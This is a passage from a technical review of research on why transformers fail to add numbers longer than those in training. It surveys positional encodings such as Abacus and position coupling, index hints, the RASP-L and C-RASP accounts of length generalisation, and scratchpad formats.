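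Kazemnejad and colleagues prove by construction that a decoder-only transformer can work out exact positions without any encoding. Every sequence begins with a start marker. One attention head gives equal weight to all the tokens so far, and its value is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. The average at position t is then 1/t, and later parts of the network can recover t from it. A second proof shows that later layers can then make their attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. In this construction, neighbouring positions become harder to distinguish as the sequence grows, because 1/5 and 1/6 differ by 0.033 but 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only 0.0001. The proofs also don't establish that training finds such a solution. When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained networks, the networks without an encoding most resembled those with T5's relative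 bias.

"The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers" compared T5's bias, ALiBi, RoPE, sinusoidal absolute positions, and no encoding on ten tasks, including addition, copying and sorting. Each network had about 107 million weights and was trained from scratch on a single task. Most tasks used lengths up to 20 for training and up to 40 for testing. At the trained lengths, all five schemes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy on most tasks. On longer inputs, networks without an encoding had the best average rank, followed by T5's bias and then ALiBi, while RoPE and absolute positions did poorly. These average ranks compare the schemes across all ten tasks, but don't measure how well any of them adds long numbers.

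### Giving matching digits the same position

The encodings that have worked best for addition use knowledge of how numbers are written. Ruoss and colleagues proposed one component, randomised positions, in 2023. According to *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, each training problem gets a random set of positions, in increasing order, from a much larger range. A six-token problem might get positions 3, 11, 12, 40, 57 and 90. Short problems can then train the vectors that long problems will need, but the positions still don't show which digits to add together.

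Abacus, the encoding introduced in that paper, supplies the missing information by restarting the count at the beginning of each number. All numbers in the experiments have their units digit first, so units digits always get the first position, tens digits the second, and so on. During training, a random offset between 1 and 100 shifts the count by the same amount for every number in a batch. During testing, the count starts at 1.

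The networks had 16 layers (or fewer layers applied repeatedly) and trained for a day on one graphics processor, with operands of up to 20 digits. On longer operands, up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus scored 92.9%. Feeding the input back in at later layers and applying a block of layers twice raised that to 99.1%. Both figures are averages over three training runs, whereas Zhou and colleagues reported the best of ten.

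The length of the numbers these networks can add depends on the maximum offset used in training. With offsets of up to 101, the last digit of a 20-digit number can get position 120 in training, and five networks trained this way scored 95% or more at 120 digits. With smaller maximum offsets, accuracy broke down at shorter lengths. Abacus networks can therefore add numbers longer than any they trained on, but only if training included the position vectors those numbers need.

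Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, arrived at nearly the same idea independently. They keep the operands in the usual order, pad the shorter one with zeros, and write the answer units first with one extra place for a final carry. The sum 42 + 39 = 81 therefore becomes 42+39=180. Positions start from a random number in training, here 6:

| Token | 4 | 2 | + | 3 | 9 | = | 1 | 8 | 0 |
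|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Absolute encoding puts the three units digits (2, 9 and the 1 in the answer) at positions 2, 5 and 7. Position coupling puts all three at 7 and all the tens digits at 6. If the first number grows to 142 and the second is padded to 039, the absolute positions of the units digits change to 3, 7 and 9. Their coupled positions still match, as they would for numbers of any length.

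This makes the remaining work much simpler, because the network can use the same rule in every column: attend to the current position and the one below it. Suppose it has just written the 1, at coupled position 7, and must now write the tens digit. One attention head can pick out the two operand digits at position 6, 4 and 3, which total 7. Another can pick out the three digits at position 7, which are 2, 9 and the 1 just written. Since 2 and 9 make 11, the column carries, and the next digit is 7 plus 1, or 8.

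Cho and colleagues prove that one layer with two attention heads is enough to carry this out. If each token's vector has d entries, with d at least 21, their network adds numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 21 entries that is only 2 digits, but with 41 it is 4,094. They prove it by specifying suitable weights by hand, so the result concerns what such a network can represent and not what training produces. However, when they trained a one-layer, two-head network on sums of up to five digits and looked at its attention on six-digit sums, the two heads had patterns very close to those in the proof.

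In their main experiments, Cho and colleagues trained one-layer networks with four heads on different ranges of lengths, with eight runs for each range. They count a length as solved if the median run gets more than 95% of answers entirely right. Networks trained on up to 10 digits solved lengths up to 70, those trained on up to 20 solved lengths up to 135, and those trained on up to 30 solved lengths up to 200, the longest the range of positions allowed. They also report strong results at 500 digits after training on up to 160.

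For each run, the researchers kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on 200-digit problems. The network never trained on those problems, but using them to choose the version makes the scores somewhat better than an experimenter with only short problems could expect. Networks with one to five layers did about equally well, and those with six did slightly worse, perhaps because a larger network has more ways to fit the training lengths with a shortcut.

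### No encoding against a designed one

Kazemnejad and colleagues conclude that decoder-only transformers can generalise well to longer sequences without an explicit positional encoding. But when Cho and colleagues trained six-layer networks without an encoding on addition with up to 30 digits, using zero-padding and answers written units first, the networks did not generalise well to longer sums. For most of this comparison, Cho and colleagues used Kazemnejad and colleagues' released code, so a difference in implementation does not obviously explain the disagreement.

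The two findings are compatible because the rivals in the earlier ranking were all general-purpose encodings, none of which marks place value. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* treats no encoding and FIRE as the strongest earlier options for units-first addition, and Abacus beat both. Most of the Abacus networks in that paper have no other positional encoding, so they are in effect no-encoding networks with place-value labels added. The network can get the order of the two numbers and the answer from the rule against attending to later tokens, while the labels identify the columns.

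A single-layer transformer cannot do addition without a positional encoding because, as explained earlier, it gives the same first answer digit for 47+15= and 74+15=. Cho and colleagues calculated that it could score at most 6.2% on three-digit sums and 0.13% on five-digit sums.

More recent evidence from outside arithmetic supports leaving out the positional encoding when the network has no information about which tokens match. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, point out that a longer input introduces both new positions and new distances between related tokens. They kept the input at 256 tokens and varied only the distance. Eight-layer decoder-only networks learned to copy ten random tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 places and were then tested on shorter and longer delays.

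Networks with RoPE, ALiBi or no encoding all did well at the trained delays. Outside that range, the networks without an encoding did best and those with RoPE did worst, even though every position was familiar. Nevermann and Gros scored one token at a time and supplied the correct earlier tokens, which is much more lenient than exact match. They suspect the difficult step is working out how far back the relevant marker is. An adder with unlabelled digits faces a similar problem, since the distance to the matching digit grows with the operands. Coupled positions avoid this problem because matching digits have the same position at every length.

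Training on a wider range of delays let these copying networks handle longer delays, but the gain was smaller than the increase in the training range. When the training range doubled for the position-coupled adders, the length they could handle grew almost in proportion, from 70 digits to 135. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but we would expect this contrast if learning to measure distance is the hard part.

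The choice of positional encoding may matter less for large language models on short problems. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three models, each with over a billion weights, on program code with inputs of 1,024 tokens. The model using RoPE broke down on longer code, while the models using ALiBi and no encoding kept working at up to almost twice the trained length. In a preliminary trial, they then fine-tuned all three on the small tasks, and the models performed identically. The tasks were far shorter than 1,024 tokens, so they contained no unfamiliar positions.

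### How much of the algorithm the encoding supplies

Place-value encodings align the operands' digits for the network. One can object that this gives the network half of the algorithm, because the designer decides which digits belong together and marks them in the input. The network then has to learn only a table of 200 cases and a way of tracking the carry. On this view, a correct 200-digit sum reflects the designer's understanding of addition and leaves open whether a transformer could discover the algorithm from examples.

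The objection seems right as a point about discovery. Cho and colleagues themselves describe their method as a way to build the known structure of a task into a transformer, and they leave tasks with unknown structure to future work. Sorting experiments with Abacus show how specific the help is. The networks were trained to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus scored 68.63% and FIRE 55.32%. Abacus labels the digits within a number, which does not help the network keep track of a longer list. When the list grew to 30 numbers instead, Abacus scored only 9.67% and FIRE 21.35%.

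These networks depend on a program to assign the positions each time. Children also get help with alignment, since they learn to write the numbers in columns, but a child who has learned this can usually set out a longer sum without help.

The objection is much weaker when the results are used to diagnose why networks fail on longer sums. If an experimenter supplies only the alignment, with no help on the column table, and the failure largely disappears, then alignment was most of what the network lacked. Two comparisons by Cho and colleagues strengthen this argument. First, they trained networks on absolute positions with a random starting point, so that every position vector got some training. These networks still failed on longer sums, so untrained vectors were not the whole problem. Second, they tested RoPE, which failed as soon as the numbers exceeded the trained 40 digits. When they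 calculated its rotations from coupled positions and randomly rescaled the angles during training, 12-layer networks generalised much better, up to 100 digits.

A test of alignment without addition supports the same conclusion. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, networks receive two strings of zeros, one of which contains a single 1, and must write the longer string with the 1 in its original place. For example, 001 and 00000 give 00100. The task involves no carrying, yet networks with FIRE or no encoding generalised less far than networks with Abacus. Even with Abacus, accuracy was lower than on addition, mostly because the networks wrote one zero too many or too few.

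For these small networks, the obstacle to adding longer numbers was largely operand alignment. Labels are not always enough, since simplified place-value schemes did not enable Shintani's tiny networks to add longer numbers. Those networks had trained on two-digit numbers in a single layout, whereas Cho and colleagues varied both the number of digits and the starting position. Training only on two-digit numbers does little to make a network apply the same rule at every position, even when the labels make that possible.

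## Digit order and index hints

Position coupling and Abacus put place-value labels into the position vectors. An experimenter can instead write the labels into the problem as ordinary tokens, which leaves the network itself unchanged. These labels are index hints: a marker stands before each digit, and digits of equal place value get the same marker. With hints, 42+39=81 becomes

a4b2+a3b9=a8b1

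where a marks the tens and b the units.

Experimenters often combine hints with the reversed (units-first) format, as in a4b2+a3b9=b1a8. The network can then compute each answer digit from only two input digits and the previous carry, but reversal does not help it find those two digits. The networks that Lee and colleagues trained on the reversed format still failed beyond their training lengths.

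### How a network can use a hint

A transformer can follow a hint with an induction head, a pattern of attention that finds an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves the token after it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how two layers can do this. For example, after the sequence a4b2+a3b9=b, the network has to produce the units digit.

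1. In the first layer, every token attends to the token just before it and copies it. The 2 and the 9 now each carry the information "after b", while the 4 and the 3 carry "after a".
2. In the second layer, the query at the final b matches every token that carries "after b". The attention weight falls on the 2 and the 9, in equal shares, which is enough to determine their total.

The first layer attends only one token back, and the second layer's attention does not depend on distance, so the same weights work for operands of any length. Without hints, the network has no unique label to match. In 42, for example, the token before the 2 is a 4, which appears about five times in a typical 50-digit number.

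Zhou and colleagues at Apple wrote a complete program for hinted, units-first addition that relies on this kind of lookup. After b1a, it finds the tens digit as follows:

1. It has already paired the digits of the second operand with those of the first by looking up their hints, and stored the column totals: 7 after a and 11 after b.
2. The current token is a, so it retrieves the 7.
3. The previous hint was b, whose total was 11. That is more than 9, so there is a carry and the next digit is 8.

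If the previous column's total is exactly 9, the program checks the digit it wrote for that column. A 0 means that a carry came into that column and continues into the next one.

### The RASP-L conjecture

The program is written in RASP-L, which Zhou and colleagues designed to contain only operations that a transformer can learn easily. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a readable way to specify what a transformer computes. A RASP-L program can apply a fixed rule to every token, combine two sequences token by token, and gather information from earlier tokens that meet some condition, as attention does. Each line of the program corresponds to at most one transformer layer.

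The rules let a program check which of two positions comes first and step to the next or previous one, but not add two positions, halve one, or turn a position into an ordinary number. Zhou and colleagues argue that no natural set of position vectors supports such arithmetic at every length, so vectors trained on inputs of length 20 will probably not support it at length 50.

An ordinary addition program breaks these rules at almost every step:

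| Step in an ordinary program | Why RASP-L forbids it |
|---|---|
| Halve the length of the input to find where the second number starts | It requires division of a position |
| Work through the columns from right to left | A token can use only earlier tokens |
| Repeat the same step for each column | There are no loops |
| Fetch the digit at a calculated position | A calculated value cannot serve as a position |

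Index hints and reversed digit order remove these obstacles. With hints, the model can find matching digits by their labels instead of calculating their positions. Writing the units first puts the columns in the order the calculation needs. The network also runs once for each token it writes, and this repetition replaces the loop.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a decoder-only transformer, once it performs almost perfectly on its training distribution, is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

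1. **Realisability.** A single transformer, with one setting of its weights, can perform the task at every length.
2. **Simplicity.** A RASP-L program can express that solution.
3. **Diversity.** The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and goes wrong elsewhere.

The third condition requires the data to rule out every proxy algorithm shorter than the intended one. The conjecture is based on a simple model of learning, in which a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. This would explain why a network might learn one rule for all columns rather than a separate table for each. Zhou and colleagues present RASP-L as a tool for predicting behaviour and do not claim that trained weights literally contain the program.

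Zhou and colleagues tested the model of learning on a small problem whose training data fit more than one rule. The network receives 20 bits and must say whether all of them are 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so a network could ignore them and make no errors. The shortest RASP-L program searches the whole input for a 0, and ignoring the last five bits would make the program longer. When the researchers placed a 0 among those bits, the trained network gave the right answer every time. A rival theory, in which networks learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, predicts that the network will ignore those bits.

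Strictly speaking, the hinted addition program does not satisfy the first condition. RASP-L stores each token as an 8-bit number, so it has only 256 different tokens, and a number with more than 256 digits would run out of distinct hints. This limit does not matter at 50 digits, but it became important in later theory.

### Addition with and without hints

Zhou and colleagues compared four tasks for which they could write a short RASP-L program with three for which they could not. The first four were counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Networks generalised well on all four. For example, those trained on counts of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect at 150. Networks trained only on counts of a single length did not generalise to longer ones, as the diversity condition predicts.

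Plain addition was in the other group, with parity and copying strings with repeats. On addition and parity, the networks did no better than chance once the input was five or more tokens longer than any in training. Chance accuracy for exact match on a long sum is practically zero. Random shifts during training had covered all the position vectors, as in the similar test by Cho and colleagues, so untrained vectors cannot explain the failure.

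With index hints, the same kind of network could add longer numbers. Zhou and colleagues trained six-layer networks with learned absolute positional encoding on numbers of up to 45 digits and tested them on 50-digit sums with randomly drawn operands. They report strong length generalisation in both digit orders over 20 training runs. This increase is small compared with that of position coupling, which went from 30 digits to 200, but plain addition with the same positional encoding had failed within five tokens beyond the training length. Networks with rotary encoding did worse on hinted addition, as they did on the other tasks.

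Digit order made little difference to these scores, although the program for writing the leading digit first is much longer. In most random sums, the leftmost few columns determine the leading digit. However, networks learned the units-first format faster, and scores for the two orders differed on a hard-carry test.

The addition result is better evidence for the conjecture than the comparison of seven tasks. Anyone can sort tasks into easy and hard after seeing which ones fail, and failing to write a short program for a task does not prove that none exists. For addition, Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to identify the steps that are hard for a transformer, changed the format to avoid them, and obtained the predicted improvement.

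### Looking tokens up by content

Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, reach a similar explanation from experiments with pre-trained language models. They distinguish retrieving a token by index, as a program fetches the 23rd element of an array, from retrieving it by content, which means finding the token that matches some description. They argue that attention is well suited to retrieval by content, and that training on ordinary text strengthens this because the exact position of a word seldom matters.

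Most of their experiments use parity. They fine-tuned three models of 350 to 560 million parameters, each with a different positional encoding, on strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested them on up to 60 bits. Each model wrote the running parity after each bit, so at each step it needed only the previous parity and one new bit. When the whole input came first and the running parities followed instead, the models did little better on longer strings than models that gave only the final answer.

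Ebrahimi and colleagues then alternated the input bits with the running parities, so that the next bit was always the most recent token. With this format, the 560-million-parameter model generalised perfectly. The calculation was the same in both formats, so the difficulty must have been in finding the right bit. Attribution maps, which estimate how much each input token influences the output, support this explanation. For a model trained on the original format, the maps were orderly up to the 20th bit and scrambled from there on.

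Ebrahimi and colleagues also solved the problem without moving the bits, by putting a randomly chosen English word before each bit and the same word before the corresponding running parity. They call these hints mnemonics. With mnemonics, the model was again perfect up to 60 bits, and it made almost no difference whether the model wrote the words itself or was given them.

Several altered versions failed, and each failure rules out a different explanation:

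| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The same symbol before every bit | Whether extra tokens help by giving the model more room to compute |
| Different words in the input and the output | Whether it is enough to make every bit distinguishable |
| Ten colour names in a repeating cycle | Whether labels still work when several bits share one |
| The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on | Whether labels work when the higher ones never appeared in training |

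Only matching, unambiguous and familiar labels helped. Putting a label before every third bit worked about as well as labelling every bit. The model could evidently count a place or two from a label, but not across the whole input.

The same approach worked for addition over a shorter range. Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on operands of 5 to 10 digits and tested it on operands of up to 14. Giving digits of equal place value the same label improved accuracy on the longer sums, and padding the shorter operand with zeros made the task even easier.

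Two of their results complicate the explanation. When they switched the labels from English words to numerals at test time, accuracy on parity fell, so the model had not learned a general rule to "find the same token again". When they trained the model from random weights, mnemonics did not help. They suggest that following a mnemonic takes two skills, finding the matching word and then reading the token beside it, and that the second may come from pre-training on text. Yet the networks of Zhou and colleagues started from random weights and learned to use hints. The two experiments differ in model size, positional encoding, range of training lengths and choice of labels, and neither shows which difference matters.

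### Whether a hinted sum is still addition

A critic could say that hints change the task, as place-value encodings do, because a program has already worked out the place value of every digit. The program must count from the right-hand end of each number to do this, which is the kind of position arithmetic that RASP-L excludes. The network can add plain numbers only with the program's help.

This is correct, and training the network to write the hints itself would not work well. To turn 4077 into a4b0c7d7, it would have to copy a string with repeated digits, and copying with repeats is one of the tasks on which Zhou and colleagues' networks failed at longer lengths.

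Even with index hints, the network must still learn to add columns, track the carry, match the labels, write the answer's labels in the right order and stop after the last one, all at lengths it has not seen. The altered mnemonics show that labels help only as pointers, since labels that did not point to anything did not help with parity.

No way of writing a sum is entirely neutral. Zero-padding and units-first answers also help the network, and Zhou and colleagues' hinted format includes padding to equal length. Any claim about what a network has learned therefore has to specify the format. The evidence supports saying that the transformer learned to add numbers with labelled columns, including some longer than those in training. Saying only that it "learned addition" suggests that it can also add plain numbers, a test that the plain-format networks failed.

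### Formal versions of the conjecture

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their conjecture is not fully formal. Finding the shortest RASP-L program for a task is probably intractable, and the conjecture does not predict how far a network will generalise. It was also hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program, because they had not completely formalised the language.

Huang and colleagues replaced it with C-RASP, an existing language with exact rules, which they extended with information about positions. A C-RASP program counts the earlier tokens that satisfy a condition, then adds, subtracts and compares the counts. It can use position only to look a fixed distance back or to follow a repeating pattern, such as every second place.

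Length generalisation has been proved for an idealised learner. At each stage n, the learner sees the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. It then chooses a transformer that reproduces all of these outputs and has nearly the smallest possible complexity penalty, which also discourages attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then from some n onwards the chosen transformer is also right on all inputs of up to n tokens. This is because the penalty leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms to choose from, and each wrong one fails on some input that the learner eventually sees.

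Huang and colleagues also prove that addition of n-digit numbers is outside the class of tasks with this guarantee. They split the input between two people, Alice and Bob. If a transformer of the required kind can do the task, Alice can tell Bob everything he needs to know about the first half in about C × log N bits, where N is the length of each half and C is a constant. For addition, Alice and Bob each hold one operand. If Bob could work out the sum, he could subtract his own number to recover all of Alice's digits, which takes about 3.3 bits per digit. Doubling the length of the operands doubles the information he needs but adds only a constant amount to Alice's message, so for long enough numbers the message is too short. The argument applies whichever digit of the answer comes first, so reversal alone does not bring plain addition within the guarantee.

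Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. C-RASP predicted which of eight algorithmic tasks the networks would generalise on, and which of 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite-state automaton can recognise. The networks generalised on the 13 languages for which Huang and colleagues had found a C-RASP program and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists. They chose the training settings based on performance on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so the results show what a well-tuned network can do.

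The theory assumes a learner that sees every short input and fits all of them exactly, while real training uses gradient descent on a sample. It covers only networks with absolute positional encodings or none, so the success of position coupling on long sums does not contradict it. It does not specify the training length at which generalisation begins.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no general formula for that length can exist. Such a formula would let us decide whether any two C-RASP programs are equivalent by comparing them on all inputs up to the stated length, and the paper proves that no procedure can decide this. Two programs can therefore agree on every input up to an enormous length and still differ on longer ones. The paper does give an exponential bound for a restricted part of C-RASP, which matches transformers with fixed numerical precision.

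The predictions have held up well since. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers again generalised reliably on languages that have such a program, while performance collapsed rapidly on those that don't. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (September 2026) still described C-RASP as the most predictive account available, but noted that problems remain.

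Recent work analyses index hints formally. C-RASP assumes a fixed set of tokens, but unique hints require more tokens as the numbers get longer. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) uses an extension, C\*-RASP, with an unlimited supply of tokens that a program can test for a match without referring to each one by name. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, build on this with "signpost tokens", a generalisation of index hints. They prove that an idealised learner with signposts can learn to carry out any computation, at any length, if it writes down its intermediate steps in a suitable form. With a fixed set of tokens and standard positional encodings, the guarantee covers a much smaller class of problems.

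Real models have a fixed vocabulary, but they also have a limit on input length, and Kraus and colleagues point out that a model that can read N tokens needs only N/2 signposts. Training must still include all of them, so the researchers start each problem at a random signpost, much as position coupling starts its count at a random number. On two tasks other than arithmetic, evaluating logical formulas and tracking permutations, signposts improved generalisation from length 30 towards 60. Those results come from the best three of seven seeds, chosen with the help of some longer problems. Signposts also generally helped three existing language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which saw them only in prompt examples.

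## Scratchpads: writing out the steps

Index hints help a network find the right digits, but a transformer can still carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps each time it produces a token, because it has a fixed number of layers. Scratchpads address this limit by having the model write intermediate steps before its final answer. With large language models, people usually call this chain of thought.

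Suppose a task takes n steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Without a scratchpad, the network has to complete all n steps in one pass. With a scratchpad, it makes n predictions of one step each, writing each result as ordinary tokens that it reads in the next pass.

Zhou and colleagues at Apple use this to explain why parity is harder for a transformer than hinted addition. The running parity of a string of bits does not appear in the input. In units-first addition, the network can work out the carry from the digits it has already written, so the answer partly serves as a scratchpad. A separate scratchpad can still make addition easier by recording the carry and which digits come next.

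### One sum in full

To train a network to use a scratchpad, the experimenter adds the steps to every training problem, and the network learns to predict them along with the answer. The example below follows a layout from *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022), where C is the carry and A is the answer so far. The sum is 478 + 356:

```
4 7 8 has 3 digits.
3 5 6 has 3 digits.
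4 7 8 + 3 5 6 , C=0 , 8+6+0=14 , A->4 , C->1
4 7 + 3 5 , A=4 , C=1 , 7+5+1=13 , A->3 , C->1
4 + 3 , A=3 4 , C=1 , 4+3+1=8 , A->8 , C->0
+ , A=8 3 4 , C=0 , END
8 3 4
```

After adding each column, the network copies the operands without their last digits. The next two digits to add are therefore always the last in each number, so the network can align the operands by copying correctly.

The copying makes the text long. For two n-digit numbers, the calculation lines contain 1.5 × n × (n + 1) digits of remaining operands and partial answers. That is 18 digits for this sum, 165 for a ten-digit sum and 15,150 for a hundred-digit sum. A network that has learned to write every step for short numbers must find its place in a much longer text when the numbers grow.

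### The first experiments

*Show Your Work* (2021) fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with operands of one to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned to add numbers of these lengths when they used a scratchpad, but even the largest failed to learn the task without one. On nine-digit and ten-digit numbers, models with a scratchpad improved steadily with size, while those without one failed completely. The improvement was encouraging, but the test went only two digits beyond the training lengths.

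The parity task that Anil and colleagues used in 2022 has an obvious step-by-step solution for strings of any length, which is to read the bits in order and record the parity so far. They found that the number of ones, which is how many times the running parity changes, seemed a more relevant measure of length for transformers than the number of bits. However, *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) lists the paper by Anil and colleagues among five that found no significant gain in length generalisation from training or fine-tuning on scratchpads.

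Lee and colleagues compared four formats for three-digit addition: plain, reversed, a simplified scratchpad and a detailed one much like the example above. The simplified scratchpad gives only the digit and carry for each column (A->4, C->1 and so on), so the network still has to find the operand digits itself. Networks trained on the plain format never reached 100% accuracy, while those trained on the other three did. The more detail a format included, the fewer examples the network needed, though each detailed example is many times longer than a plain one. These networks started from random weights, so scratchpads can help without any pre-training on text. These results are for the trained lengths, however, and a network trained on three-digit addition in the detailed format could not add four-digit numbers.

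Earlier work had found that the format of a scratchpad can affect a model's performance considerably, so Kazemnejad and colleagues varied it systematically. They divided each step into five parts, which they could include or leave out:

| Part | For the units of 53726 + 1917 |
|---|---|
| Step input | The digits 6 and 7 |
| Computation | 6 + 7 + carry = 13 |
| Output | 3 |
| Variable update | The carry becomes 1 |
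| Remaining input | 5372 + 191 |

They trained networks on problems of length up to 8, because longer scratchpads used too much memory. They combined the scratchpad formats with all five positional encodings from their main comparison. Of the mathematical and reasoning tasks they tried, a scratchpad helped only with addition, whichever format and encoding they used. The choice of encoding still affected the results, so even with the steps written out, the networks needed a reliable way of finding the right tokens.

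### Checking the steps one by one

A wrong answer alone gives little indication of where the model made its error. If the model writes out its steps in a scratchpad, a short program can check whether each line copies the previous one correctly, whether the column total is right and whether the carry reaches the next column. For example, when Lee and colleagues' network attempted 8465 + 3541, its scratchpad showed that it had miscopied the operands but added the columns correctly.

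A network can write every step correctly at the trained lengths and still use a proxy algorithm to locate digits. If the network is trained only on three-digit sums, the next digit to add is always a fixed number of tokens back from a given point in the scratchpad. The network could learn those distances, or it could learn to look for the last digit of each remaining number. Both rules produce identical scratchpads for three-digit sums, so checking every line would not distinguish them. The lines are longer in a four-digit sum, so the learned distances lead to the wrong tokens.

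The digits also appear in more than one place, so the network can read them from the previous line or from the original problem. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how far back the attention of their addition networks reached when the scratchpad contained all five parts. The most successful networks, those with T5's relative bias or no positional encoding, attended to both nearby and distant tokens. ALiBi networks attended mostly to nearby tokens, while networks with rotary or absolute positions spread their attention more evenly. These measurements are averages over all layers and heads, so they do not show which copy of a digit a network relied on.

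### A scratchpad that helps and one that harms

For parity, Zhou and colleagues at Apple combined a scratchpad with index hints. The network writes a plus sign for even, then goes through the ones in the input. For each, it writes the hint and the new parity, with a minus sign for odd. The string 01101 becomes

a0b1c1d0e1 > + b − c + e −

and the last sign is the answer. To take each step, the network needs only the latest sign and the next hint with a 1 after it. Some of the runs trained on up to 30 bits were perfect at 50 bits, and all those trained on up to 40 bits were. Without a scratchpad, the networks could not even fit the training data.

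A second parity scratchpad was much less successful. The network first wrote the number of ones modulo 10, then the parity. This simplifies the last step, but the network still has to count all the ones in a single pass. No run generalised significantly to longer strings, and training took longer even though the scratchpad was much shorter.

The hints probably explain why Zhou and colleagues succeeded at parity while Kazemnejad and colleagues, who used unlabelled bits, saw no benefit from scratchpads. This explanation would also fit the experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues, in which writing the running parity after the input helped little on longer strings until matching labels linked the two. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) provides further evidence. Its networks trained on parity with a scratchpad at lengths of 10 to 40 and were tested on lengths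 of up to 200. Although the networks still wrote out the steps, length generalisation became significantly worse when the experimenters replaced a form of position coupling with other encodings.

A scratchpad made networks worse at finding the mode, the most frequent symbol in a sequence. Without one, networks could already do this for sequences longer than those in training. Even networks trained on sequences of up to 10 symbols had a median accuracy of 50% at 60 symbols. Zhou and colleagues then added a scratchpad that seems natural to a person but requires the network to sort the symbols. Training slowed down, and accuracy on longer sequences fell, both for the whole output and for the final answer alone. A version without the sorting also did much worse than no scratchpad.

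The two tasks differ in how hard the steps are for a transformer. Parity requires a chain of updates that does not fit into one pass, and the first scratchpad breaks that chain into easy steps. The mode has a short solution in RASP-L, so there was no chain to break up, and the scratchpad made the network produce intermediate results that were harder to compute than the answer.

### Copying each line with small changes

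Hou and colleagues designed a scratchpad around copying, which some transformers can do well at unfamiliar lengths. They took the idea from the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol, may replace it and moves one place left or right. At each step, the new tape is a copy of the old one with a small change. A "Turing program" writes out these successive tapes as text. In their format, 478 + 356 looks like this:

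```
478+356
47i+35g(1,4)
4h+3f(1,34)
e+d(0,834)
834
```

Letters mark the digits that the program is adding, with a for 0, b for 1 and so on up to j for 9. In the second line, i and g are 8 and 6, which total 14, so the brackets contain a carry of 1 and an answer digit of 4. The next line drops those two digits and marks the pair to their left.

The networks had 150 million parameters and used Hard-ALiBi, a positional encoding that had worked well for copying. In this encoding, some attention heads can attend only to the last few tokens, while the others can attend to everything but receive no positional information. Such a network can copy by finding where the last few tokens it wrote occurred in the previous line, then writing the token that followed them there.

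After training on operands of 2 to 50 digits, the model got 98% of 100-digit sums right, on a test of 288 problems. It could use only the most recent 500 tokens at any time, enough for the current line and the one before it. A 100-digit sum takes more than 15,000 tokens in this format, and an error in any of them is likely to spoil the answer. If errors occurred independently, 98% accuracy would mean roughly one error per 750,000 tokens.

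Results on longer sums varied considerably across five training runs with different random seeds, though less than in the runs of Zhou and colleagues at DeepMind. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that in some of their experiments performance declines soon after the trained lengths, and that the long scratchpads may be impractical in practice. They also drew the test digits at random. The copying method described above fails when the same short sequence occurs twice in a line, as in 7777777777. If the trained networks copy this way, they should do worse on such numbers, but a random test would almost never include one.

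Hou and colleagues prove that a program in a language close to RASP-L can simulate Turing machines for a long time, provided no such repeats occur. They also trained networks to predict single steps of ten randomly generated machines, and the predictions were almost perfect on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. They note that this does not guarantee a network could carry out many steps in a row, because errors can accumulate.

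*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) finds that a network given room to write, but no supervision of the steps, still has difficulty learning tasks that depend on many parts of the input at once. Supervising every step can overcome this difficulty, but the network may still generalise poorly outside its training distribution. The proposed remedy is an inductive scratchpad, in which the network generates each new state from only the problem and the previous state, so older steps cannot affect the result directly, however many there are. Two special tokens control this behaviour.

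### Repeating a step without a growing text

A model could avoid searching through its own working altogether if it could move to the digits it needs. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (November 2025) tests this with a much simpler model than a transformer. It moves around a grid of symbols, and at each step it reads one cell, may overwrite it, and then stays or moves to a neighbouring cell. If x is the symbol in the current cell and h is the model's internal state, a list of numbers, then

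new h = A(x) h  symbol to write = the largest entry of B(x) h  move = the largest entry of C(x) h

where A, B and C are learned matrices that depend on x. In training, the model receives the correct symbol and the correct move at every step, from a hand-written program that does the same task.

For decimal addition, the researchers trained an 8,900-parameter model on 225 worked sums with operands of up to three digits. They found no errors in the best model at up to 2,450 digits, where a single sum takes about 12 million steps and fills the memory of their graphics processor. The model reads only the cell it is on, so longer numbers do not create unfamiliar positions for it. Its success supports the view that transformers with scratchpads fail largely because they lose their place, although the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

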